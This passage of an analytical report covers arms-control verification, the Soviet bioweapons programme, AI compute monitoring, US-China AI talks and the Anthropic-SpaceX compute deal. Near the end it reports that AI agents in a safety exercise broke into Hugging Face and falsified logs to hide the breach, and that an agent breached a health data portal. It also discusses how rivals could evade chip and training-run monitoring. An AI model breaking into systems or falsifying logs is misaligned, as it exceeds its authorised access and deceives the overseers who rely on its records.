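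One objection is that a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for reactors, so the ambition may lead to the help rather than result from it. Fuhrmann's finding about threatened countries fits either explanation. Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, argued in 2017 that the link between nuclear energy and weapons is overstated. A civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but it also attracts foreign attention, which makes secret weapons work easier to discover. The country also has more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel and parts.

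The kind of help also matters. Matthew Kroenig found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received sensitive help, such as plants for making bomb-grade material. A supplier can offer reactors without offering those plants. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* describes how the European company Urenco supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as a "black box", so the operators never learn the secret details of the design. But theft can defeat such precautions. Iran, Pakistan and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology stolen from Urenco.

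Fuhrmann also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme, which offers some support for the treaty. That may be partly because governments without nuclear ambitions are happier to sign. But Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of civilian nuclear help had persuaded some states to join, so the members were not only countries that had never wanted the bomb.

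Civilian help can make its recipients more likely to start weapons programmes even when the whole bargain prevents more programmes than it causes. Suppose ten countries would try to build a bomb without a treaty. If the treaty's promises and inspections reduce that number to two, and the civilian help then doubles it, four countries try. A researcher comparing recipients with other members would correctly find that help had doubled the risk, but there would have been six more weapons programmes without the bargain. If the help had persuaded no country to join, however, it would have been better to offer the treaty without it.

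Acton compares IAEA inspections to a burglar alarm, because they deter cheating by threatening to expose it early. Inspectors cannot physically stop a country from making a bomb. They measure the uranium or plutonium entering and leaving a plant, and a shortfall suggests that someone has taken some. But measurements are never exact and inspectors can check only a sample, so their conclusions are always probabilistic.

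This method also works only for material that a country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the NPT, had been running a large secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings at a site the IAEA regularly visited. The agency then sought much wider powers to look for undeclared work.

### When inspections help an attacker

In a 2020 article, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman asked why arms control is so rare, even though rivals could save money by limiting their arms. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises their answer, the transparency needed to show that a country is complying can threaten its security. An inspector with wide enough powers to find hidden missiles also learns where to bomb them.

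Two governments may both sincerely want an AI agreement and still be unable to find one that they can accept, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal too much to an attacker. Suppose that each would sign only if inspections had at least a 60 per cent chance of catching the other side cheating, and that neither would accept inspections that showed an attacker how to disable more than 10 per cent of its computing power. If visits to a few sites expose 10 per cent of the computing power, they meet the second condition, but their chance of catching a cheat may be only 40 per cent. Visits to every site might raise that chance to 90 per cent but expose half of the computing power, which neither government would accept.

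Iraq's experience in the 1990s shows that a state can reasonably fear inspections. The United States used the United Nations inspections there to gather intelligence for its own purposes, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found that Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons years earlier. It had little left to hide but still had a reason to obstruct inspectors, and outsiders took the obstruction as evidence of cheating.

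A government that plans to cheat can give the same reason for refusing inspectors as an honest one that fears attack, so a refusal alone is weak evidence of cheating. Governments that want an agreement badly enough may then sign one without inspections, as they did when they banned biological weapons.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

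The Soviet Union had long opposed foreign inspections on its territory, and the other powers didn't insist on them. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) explains that some powerful countries considered these weapons less effective than others they had, so checking compliance seemed less important. Chemical weapons looked more useful on the battlefield, and the later treaty banning them does include monitoring.

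The Soviet government was expanding its biological weapons programme even as the convention came into force. It created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical research but secretly worked on weapons alongside military laboratories. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce run to tens of thousands, and the highest exceed 60,000. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. One factory, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made 300 tons of anthrax agent within a year of receiving an order.

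In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth and said so publicly in 1980, but could not demand to see the laboratory, and some respected Western scientists later found the Soviet explanation plausible. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not what was growing in the tanks, and drug companies use much the same equipment as weapons factories.

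Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited several sites in January 1991, but their hosts were evasive and denied everything. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. By then it had violated the convention for 17 years, and for the first 14 no Western government had understood its scale.

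Inspections might have exposed the programme much sooner, but the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe applies here too. An inspector who learned which vaccines and detectors a country had would also know which diseases an attacker should choose. In 2001 the United States rejected inspection rules drafted by other members, arguing that they would not catch cheats and would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. Soviet leaders had a simpler reason to refuse inspections, since they were breaking the rules. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might therefore have removed one reason for the violation as well as revealing it.

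Trager thinks the convention was still valuable, because it made biological weapons disreputable. Few governments have claimed to possess them, and scientists cannot admit to working on them. He accepts that nobody can know how many countries would have built them without the convention.

The Soviet violation was enormous, but it didn't change the balance of power, because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, and if it gave its owner a decisive advantage, its rivals might have no comparable deterrent. An AI agreement without inspections would therefore be riskier than the convention was.

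### What inspectors could check in AI by 2026

AI is in one way easier to inspect than biology, because training a powerful model takes large numbers of chips that few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspector's work into making sure that supervised chips are not used for anything forbidden, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that are undeclared.

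New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only one makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could stop production. But inspectors would need China's permission to enter the factories that make Huawei's chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

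Inspectors could supervise declared chips by visiting data centres, installing cameras that reveal tampering, measuring power use and network traffic, or asking a developer to repeat part of a training run to confirm its records. If doubts remained, they could have the electricity to a whole building shut off. Some of these methods are more developed than others, and nobody has yet used them together to enforce an agreement between rival states.

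Some newer methods are meant to reveal less to the inspector. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamped fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if the data changes, but nobody can read the data from it. If an inspector later questions what the chips were doing, the developer has to show that the work it declared matches the recorded codes. This could reduce the conflict between transparency and security, because an inspector could check a training run without taking away a copy of the model. The method would not detect chips outside the declared data centres.

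Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of any scheme. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located far fewer, since the large data centres it has identified contain only 15 per cent of the chips. Further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million to an owner, but perhaps a million would still be untraced.

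Satellites and power records can help find large sites. A data centre with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws around 10 megawatts and needs a conspicuous cooling plant on an unusually small building. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none of the four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

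These figures are for owners who are not trying to hide. A government could put a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, where heavy, constant power use would surprise nobody. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although a site with 100,000 would be hard to conceal. Spies and whistleblowers might find what satellites miss, as Pasechnik's defection suggests, but nobody like him came forward for 14 years.

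Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a cheat might develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster and then use it for a large training run in a declared data centre. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods in the declared run and check its training data for signs of cheating, such as forbidden amounts of machine-written text. These checks would not catch a cheat with enough hidden chips to do both the research and the training in secret.

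### How large a hidden project would have to be

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amounts a country might need for a first bomb. Acton notes that some experts think a bomb would take less. AI has no agreed threshold for a violation that matters, and the limits researchers have proposed for a single training run vary by a factor of a thousand. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban those above 10²⁵, while Aguirre would allow up to 10²⁷, as would Miotti and colleagues.

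How many hidden chips matter depends on the limit. The table shows how long a secret cluster would take to reach each limit, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 10 months | 79 years |
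| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

If only training runs above 10²⁷ operations are dangerous, a cheater would need about 100,000 hidden chips to finish one within a year, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. If 10²⁵ operations are enough, 1,000 chips would do, and they could go unnoticed in an ordinary office building. Modifying a stolen or openly published model takes even less computation. Scher and colleagues would limit such work to 10²³ operations, which a container of 100 chips could perform in about four weeks.

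The limit also has to fall over time. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations now will take 10²⁴ in a little over three years. An agreement that inspectors can enforce at signing may later become unenforceable, even if nobody hides additional chips.

### Whether there would be time to respond

A violation also matters less if the other side can discover it and respond before it succeeds. Gan models an agreement in which the United States and China, or any leader and follower, pause developing more powerful AI for three years. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheats, it needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer.

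For the follower, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and an open race, which follows if the leader catches it cheating in time, is worth 1. If the chance of getting caught in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. The follower therefore does better to comply if q is more than about 32 per cent, so inspectors can deter cheating without being nearly certain to catch it.

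But if the follower cheats anyway, it would still have a 68 per cent chance of success. A leader that fears a decisive defeat may not accept that risk. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring. At the costs Gan assumes, each country would then spend about 5.2 on monitoring, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

A pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it lasts. Both sides keep adding chips to serve their customers, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore catch up faster, even though neither side's AI has improved in the meantime. Inspectors have less time to catch the cheating, so they need to inspect more intensively, which costs more.

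| Month in which cheating starts | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of keeping the agreement, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Since an open race is worth 1, both countries stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring shortly before the nineteenth month. If the leader would need two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls to about 11 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. These dates depend on invented values and are not forecasts, but they show that a lead which looks constant can provide less and less protection. Growing computing power causes this decline, so a limit on new chips would help a long pause last.

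An agreement is also harder to keep between rivals with similar computing power. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too little time for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. A leader that sells its rival large numbers of chips may therefore make a later pause harder to police.

Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the danger that inspections will help an attacker. If that danger grows as inspectors look harder, the agreement would fail sooner than the table suggests. The model also assumes that overtaking the leader, even briefly, makes cheating worthwhile. At the speeds Gan assumes, a leader that paused for the full three years would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so overtaking it briefly is worth less if only that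 final result matters.

Detection deters cheating only if the other side would respond to it. When Gan uses a much more pessimistic estimate, an 80 per cent chance that an immediate race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than resume racing. The follower knows this and can cheat openly. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after six months of safety research during the pause have made racing safe enough, and the agreement then holds only until about the tenth month.

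A shared commitment to safety research can also make an agreement last longer. In the original version, if both countries match the leader's level of safety research and can verify it, keeping the agreement becomes safer and cheating less tempting. Both then stay willing to pay for monitoring until about month 25 instead of month 19.

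## Sharing only safety measures and warnings

A government that doubts it could catch a rival cheating can still offer help that requires no promise in return. It might warn the rival about an accident, explain how to stop thieves from copying a model, or describe a test that exposes dangerous behaviour. The proposal is to share only information that makes the rival less dangerous without making it stronger, though it is not obvious that any such information exists.

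### Whether safety can be separated from strength

Safety measures strengthen a rival whenever they make its systems more useful. Training a model on people's ratings, for example, makes it both better behaved and easier to sell. A measure can also free money that the rival would have spent on its own safety work, or give its leaders the confidence to use AI for jobs they had kept for people.

A helper can accept some of these effects if sharing still reduces its expected harm overall. Suppose, as in the earlier example about common dangers, that a disaster would harm it by 100 units and the rival's dominance by 60. Sharing a test for deceptive behaviour lowers the chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster from 10 to 8 per cent, which reduces the helper's expected harm by 2 units. If the test also raises the chance of the rival's later dominance by half a percentage point, that adds 0.3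 units of expected harm, leaving a net gain of 1.7. But if the test raises that chance by four points, because banks and armies that had refused the rival's models now buy them, it adds 2.4 units, and the helper should not share it.

Very few technologies reduce danger while adding almost nothing to a rival's power. The lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon comes close.

### The locks on nuclear weapons

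Around 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases in Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a single American soldier guarding them. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who travelled with the group, became an early advocate of fitting the bombs with locks. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons in Europe.

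Early locks kept a weapon from firing until someone entered a code, and some were little more than combination locks. Later ones sit deep inside the warhead and disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. A thief would have to take the warhead apart to bypass one.

A lock on a nuclear weapon makes a theft or a mutiny less likely to end in a nuclear explosion, which benefits every country within reach of the weapon. It doesn't increase a bomb's explosive power or a missile's range. The United States should therefore have been willing to give locks to all its nuclear rivals, but it gave them to only some.

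The political scientist Jeffrey Ding sought to explain this in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) by comparing four cases and tracing how the decision came about in each.

| Country | Period | Kind of lock | Trust between the two sides' engineers | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Little | Yes |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Too little | No |
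| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Too little | No |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Considerable | Yes |

Hostility alone cannot explain this pattern. The United States told the Soviet Union about its locks during the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, but withheld them from China in the 1990s, when the two countries were trading and exchanging scientists. Ding's explanation is that sharing a complex lock requires far more trust than sharing a basic one.

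In December 1962, two months after the Cuban crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at the University of Michigan. A speech was enough because a Soviet engineer mainly needed the idea. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

A complex lock has to fit the particular warhead it protects. It must stop every unauthorised attempt to fire the weapon without blocking any authorised one, and designing such a lock takes much unwritten know-how. A state that teaches this know-how may reveal how its own warheads work, and the recipient may have to reveal its weapon's design.

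The recipient also has to worry about hidden weaknesses. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American locks might contain a secret "kill switch" that would let the United States disable their weapons. Suppose a lock would lower the chance of unauthorised use by half a percentage point, and that unauthorised use and a disabled arsenal would be equally disastrous for the recipient. The recipient should then refuse the lock if it thinks the chance that the helper could and would use a hidden switch is more than one in 200. An honest helper would find it very hard to reduce a rival's suspicion that far.

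Pakistan did accept simpler help. The same newspaper reported that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million to help secure Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The aid included helicopters, night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material, all of which Pakistani guards could use without letting an American engineer near a warhead.

American and Russian engineers had been in contact for years before they discussed complex devices. In 1988 scientists from each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in the Joint Verification Experiment. The heads of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits in 1992, and in 1994 the governments signed an agreement to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads.

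Ding's explanation fits all four cases, but so do some other explanations. In 1994 Russia was poor and friendlier than the Soviet Union had been, and many people feared that somebody would steal one of its warheads. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear power, so American lawyers feared that helping with its warheads would break the treaty. Accusations of Chinese nuclear spying ended the American laboratories' exchanges with China in 1999. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of complexity from these differences.

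### What contact with Chinese scientists gave each side

The United States did help China with other kinds of nuclear safety and security. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) credits this cooperation with helping make China a responsible nuclear state. China now protects its nuclear materials better and, after what Hecker calls troublesome early dealings with Pakistan, promotes international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons.

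Hecker also rejects the belief that China built its arsenal mainly by copying and stealing from the United States. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, when it had almost no scientific contact with Americans and no longer had Soviet help. These dates show that China could build bombs by itself, but not whether later contacts helped it improve them. Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, so he knows the exchanges firsthand and also has a reason to defend them.

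His account of how the contacts began shows how hard it is to control who learns what. Agnew, by then the director of Los Alamos, received a Chinese scientific delegation there in July 1978. At a banquet in Washington the following January, he told the physicist Wang Ganchang that he was interested in "defense science", not knowing that Wang had led the experimental work on China's bomb. The conversation led to an invitation to China, and Agnew eventually became the first Westerner to visit the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He took home pieces of rock for Los Alamos to analyse. The kind of ground affects the shock waves that foreign instruments detect from an underground explosion, so the friendly visit gave the United States a better means of measuring Chinese tests.

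Politics has disrupted some cooperation on safety. In 2016 the United States and China opened a joint centre near Beijing to train people in protecting nuclear materials. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation (NTI, 2026). Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. Such meetings keep engineers in touch, which matters if complex safety help depends on existing trust, but the experts cannot commit their governments to anything.

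### Which AI safety work is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues use their four risks of working with a rival to assess verification research, protocols (written procedures and standards), shared infrastructure (such as computers and software), and evaluations (tests of what an AI system can do and how it behaves).

| Area | Advances AI in general | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
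|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Unlikely, though some methods could reveal unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if it only checks claims already known to both sides | A real risk, because it may require details of chips and data centres | The rival could build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing knowledge | Very little | Very little, if they avoid sensitive topics | No direct opening, but a country can push standards that favour its own companies |
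| Infrastructure | Possible, because the same tools serve many purposes | Possible, but shared use makes the rival's progress easier to see | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Hidden flaws in software, or misuse of shared computers |
| Evaluations | Only indirectly, if developers compete for higher scores | Serious where tests show how to get the most out of a model | Serious for tests of skills such as hacking | Serious where the rival gets access to models and test systems |

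Sharing evaluations can reveal how to get more out of a model, even though evaluations only measure a model without changing it. A tester who wants to know the worst a model could do has to find the prompts that bring out its best performance. Researchers discovered that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built that instruction into some of their products. A good test of whether a model can help make a weapon also lets a would-be weapon maker measure progress. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less risk.

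Protocols are best suited to sharing because each side needs to contribute only what the other already knows. Verification research can often meet the same condition. For instance, one side can check how much computation went into the other's training run without learning how to train a better model. The Open Skies Treaty applied this principle to military flights. Members could photograph one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

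Working together on verification risks exposing more secrets than working together on protocols, and a later inspection can expose much more than the research did. Governments could therefore develop a method together and still refuse to let each other use it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find flaws in it, which would make it harder to hide a way of faking compliance. Joint development may also be the only way to get both governments to believe the results, because neither is likely to trust a device that the other built alone, just as Pakistan distrusted American locks for its nuclear weapons.

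This comparison leaves out how much danger each kind of work removes, and the most useful work may also be the riskiest. A protocol vague enough to reveal nothing may also have no effect. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, think rivals could agree on general standards for protecting a model's weights while each keeps its own defences secret. That resembles telling the Soviet Union that bombs should have locks. Helping a rival's engineers find weaknesses in their defences would prevent more thefts, but it would also show the helper how to steal the model.

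Secrecy matters less for flaws in widely used software, which Brundage and Werner want the US government to pay to fix. But attackers could study a published patch to learn about the flaw, so the publisher would want users to install it quickly.

### Whether safer systems invite riskier use

A rival may respond to a safety measure by taking more risks. The political scientist Peter Feaver has raised this concern about new nuclear states. A government that worries about theft or mutiny may keep its warheads disassembled and away from its missiles. If it receives good locks, it may feel able to assemble the weapons and hand them to units in the field, where more people can make mistakes.

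Suppose that weapons in storage carry a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of unauthorised use, and that deployed weapons carry a 2 per cent chance without locks and a 0.5 per cent chance with them. If a government deploys its weapons only because it has locks, the risk rises fivefold. If it would have deployed them anyway, the locks cut the risk by three-quarters. For a government that is certain to deploy once it has locks, providing them therefore reduces the expected risk only if the chance that it would have deployed without them was above about 21 per cent.

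The American locks give the objection some support, because Kennedy's order made it easier to leave thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe when the alternative might have been to bring some of them home. But Pakistan considered riskier deployments without American locks. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a short-range missile that it says can carry a nuclear warhead and that commanders might have to move close to the front in a war. Withholding a safety measure prevents risky behaviour only if the rival would not take the risk without it.

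Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, make a more radical argument against safety work. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. Chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher and eventually fall further. A friend who wants to protect her should refuse. Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. AI will certainly cause a serious failure at some point, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
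2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure, because they postpone it.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make matters worse.

This argument implies that nobody should provide AI safety measures to anyone, including a rival. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because the conclusion seems absurd even though the premises do not. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because the instruments do not become more dangerous each year. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether it applies to nuclear safety.

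The argument depends mostly on its first premise, as a small calculation shows. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance each year of causing its first serious failure, and safety measures would halve that chance. A failure in the first year would do 1 unit of harm, and the harm grows by 10 per cent for every year of delay. The expected harm from the first failure then depends on how long the danger lasts.

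| How long the danger lasts | Expected harm without the safety measures | Expected harm with them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| 15 years | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 20 years | 1.54 | 1.82 |
| For ever | 1.67 | 10.00 |

If the danger never ends, the safety measures make the expected harm from the first failure six times as large. If people learn to control AI within about 15 years, or stop making it more powerful, the measures reduce the expected harm because they raise the chance of avoiding serious failure entirely.

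Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone will get through safely as AI grows more powerful. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that near-perfect safety becomes harder to achieve, while almost any use of great power can do damage. Even if AI helps people improve its safety as fast as its destructive power grows, the danger will sometimes outpace the safeguards. These are good reasons to expect failures while AI keeps growing more powerful, but they do not show that its growth must continue forever. An agreement to halt it would change the odds.

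The calculation also stops at the first failure. If AI keeps its power afterwards and can fail again every year, halving the yearly chance of failure halves the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. Their reply holds for a climber, who starts again from the ground after each fall, but it would hold for AI only if a serious failure destroyed the most powerful systems or led governments to ban them.

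An early disaster that killed 10,000 people might frighten governments into stopping before a worse one, which is the best reason to take the argument seriously. But governments might also blame a rival, or decide that they need more powerful AI for protection. Justifying 10,000 preventable deaths in the hope that governments would stop would require far stronger evidence about how they would respond.

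Safety work can still encourage people to build faster. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money, and Stafford and colleagues found in their race model that modest safety improvements can lead players to use technology they had been avoiding. These are objections mainly to measures that make a system reliable enough for new and riskier jobs, and much less to warnings. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary measures that limit damage without speeding up AI development, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that AI is about to release. A warning that lets a hospital disconnect its computers before an attack reaches them limits damage in the same way.

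### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 are an attempt to exchange such warnings. According to Berkowitz, the White House said the next meeting of the dialogue would be held by November. It also said both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or "SI", though China's own statement had used the term "AI".

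On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He used the term "SI", but Shi and Liu (2026) wrote "artificial intelligence" when they reported the speech for China's state news agency in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. The difference matters if the two governments have different incidents in mind. A channel only for incidents involving superintelligence in the strict sense would have nothing to report yet, while one for all AI incidents could be used every day.

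In the speech, whose text the Treasury released, Bessent said that the United States wanted to "de-risk, not to decouple" from China, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare their "best practices" for testing powerful models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. This went further than the promise in September to discuss risks and benefits. Shi and Liu mention only the general aims of guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, and leave out the exchange of testing methods and the incident channel.

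Bessent said the dialogue would move forward when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The AI news from the leaders' talks that month was their unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions. In a working session of the dialogue, by contrast, officials would have to compare testing methods and decide which incidents to report.

Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and assign technical staff to do it. Existing proposals for the threshold give very different results. During a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide the breach by falsifying logs. Australia later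 said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorised access to computers in either country, would cover a similar breach of a Chinese website, but Kyle Chan's proposal, which focuses on serious physical or economic harm, might not.

A company also cannot report an incident that its own AI has concealed, as with the falsified logs. Bucknall and colleagues note that public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and so miss those that companies keep private. They suggest that countries agree on what counts as an incident and what information to share with whom. They consider such work on protocols one of the safest areas for cooperation.

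The warnings would carry more risk than the definition. A government could warn its rival that an agent has escaped, and explain which kinds of computers it is attacking and how to block it, while doing little to advance AI in general. But a full account of how the agent escaped could teach the rival a new method of attack, and a list of the computers it had entered would expose weaknesses in the sender's own country. A government could also abuse the channel by passing off a deliberate attack as an accident, or by sending a false alarm to make the other side shut down important systems. Each side can limit these dangers by sending only what the other needs for its defence, and by checking warnings against its own evidence when there is time.

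Bessent's exchange of testing methods could fall almost anywhere on the scale of risk, because the phrase "best practices" covers both protocols and the tests themselves. Officials would be writing protocols if they compared how long companies should test a model, who should see the results and when to delay a release. Exchanging the actual tests for hacking or weapons skills would carry the most serious risks in the table above.

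Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told VOA that the realistic first step was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Such a conversation would expose few secrets and could correct dangerous misunderstandings. However, it would not give the two governments the practised routine they need in an emergency, such as an AI agent spreading through hospitals.

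The United States may also have more to report than China, because its companies run the most capable models. Suppose each warning prevents 2.5 units of harm in the country that receives it and causes the sender 1 unit of harm through embarrassment and disclosed information. If the United States sends three warnings for every one it receives, it suffers 3 units of harm and avoids 2.5, while China suffers 1 and avoids 7.5. An American official who looked only at these figures would be tempted to withhold warnings.

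But a warning can also protect its sender by stopping the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If that is worth even half a unit each time, the United States gains 1 unit overall. The benefit is greatest when relations are bad and each government suspects the other of hostile intent. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in such periods, but that its survival would depend on how well both governments protect the sensitive information they send through it.

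## Deals and pledges between rival AI developers

Two American AI developers can do business without much trust because they can sue each other over a broken contract, whereas the American and Chinese governments have no court to turn to if one of them misuses a warning. But most of what developers have promised about slowing down or helping each other appears in their executives' essays, statements of principle and social media posts rather than in contracts, so the executives can easily withdraw it.

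### What Anthropic and SpaceX agreed

In February 2026, after Anthropic announced its new valuation, Elon Musk called the company "evil" and "misanthropic" and wrote that it hated Western civilisation (Roytburg, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, 2026). He objected to Anthropic's values, not to carelessness or dishonesty. He was also a competitor. That same month, his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models.

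On 6 May, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) reports Musk's explanation that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and "was impressed". Both companies also had commercial reasons. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but its first-quarter revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80 times, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had idle chips and was about to sell shares to the public. The two companies also shared an opponent in OpenAI, which Musk was suing.

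Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's values changed between February and May. Either Musk had misjudged those values, or they mattered less to him once he wanted a tenant. In both cases, his earlier attack did not reliably predict whether he would cooperate.

Later in May, Anthropic expanded the deal to include capacity at a second site, Colossus II. SpaceX disclosed the terms in the filing for its share sale, which Willison quotes. The two companies amended the terms several times before Anthropic published its own prospectus in October. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) describes the later terms.

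| | SpaceX's filing, May 2026 | Anthropic's prospectus, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, expected from December 2026 |
| Total if the deal runs to 2029 | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| How either side can leave | 90 days' notice | 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

The $120.5 billion is a ceiling. If either company gave notice on the first possible day, one contract would end in late April 2027 and the other in late June. Even paying the full monthly fee from December through June would cost Anthropic about $22 billion, less than a fifth of the ceiling. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. Infobae reports that Anthropic mostly cannot cancel them unless the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, and that it must pay even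 for capacity it doesn't use.

### Musk's condition about harming humanity

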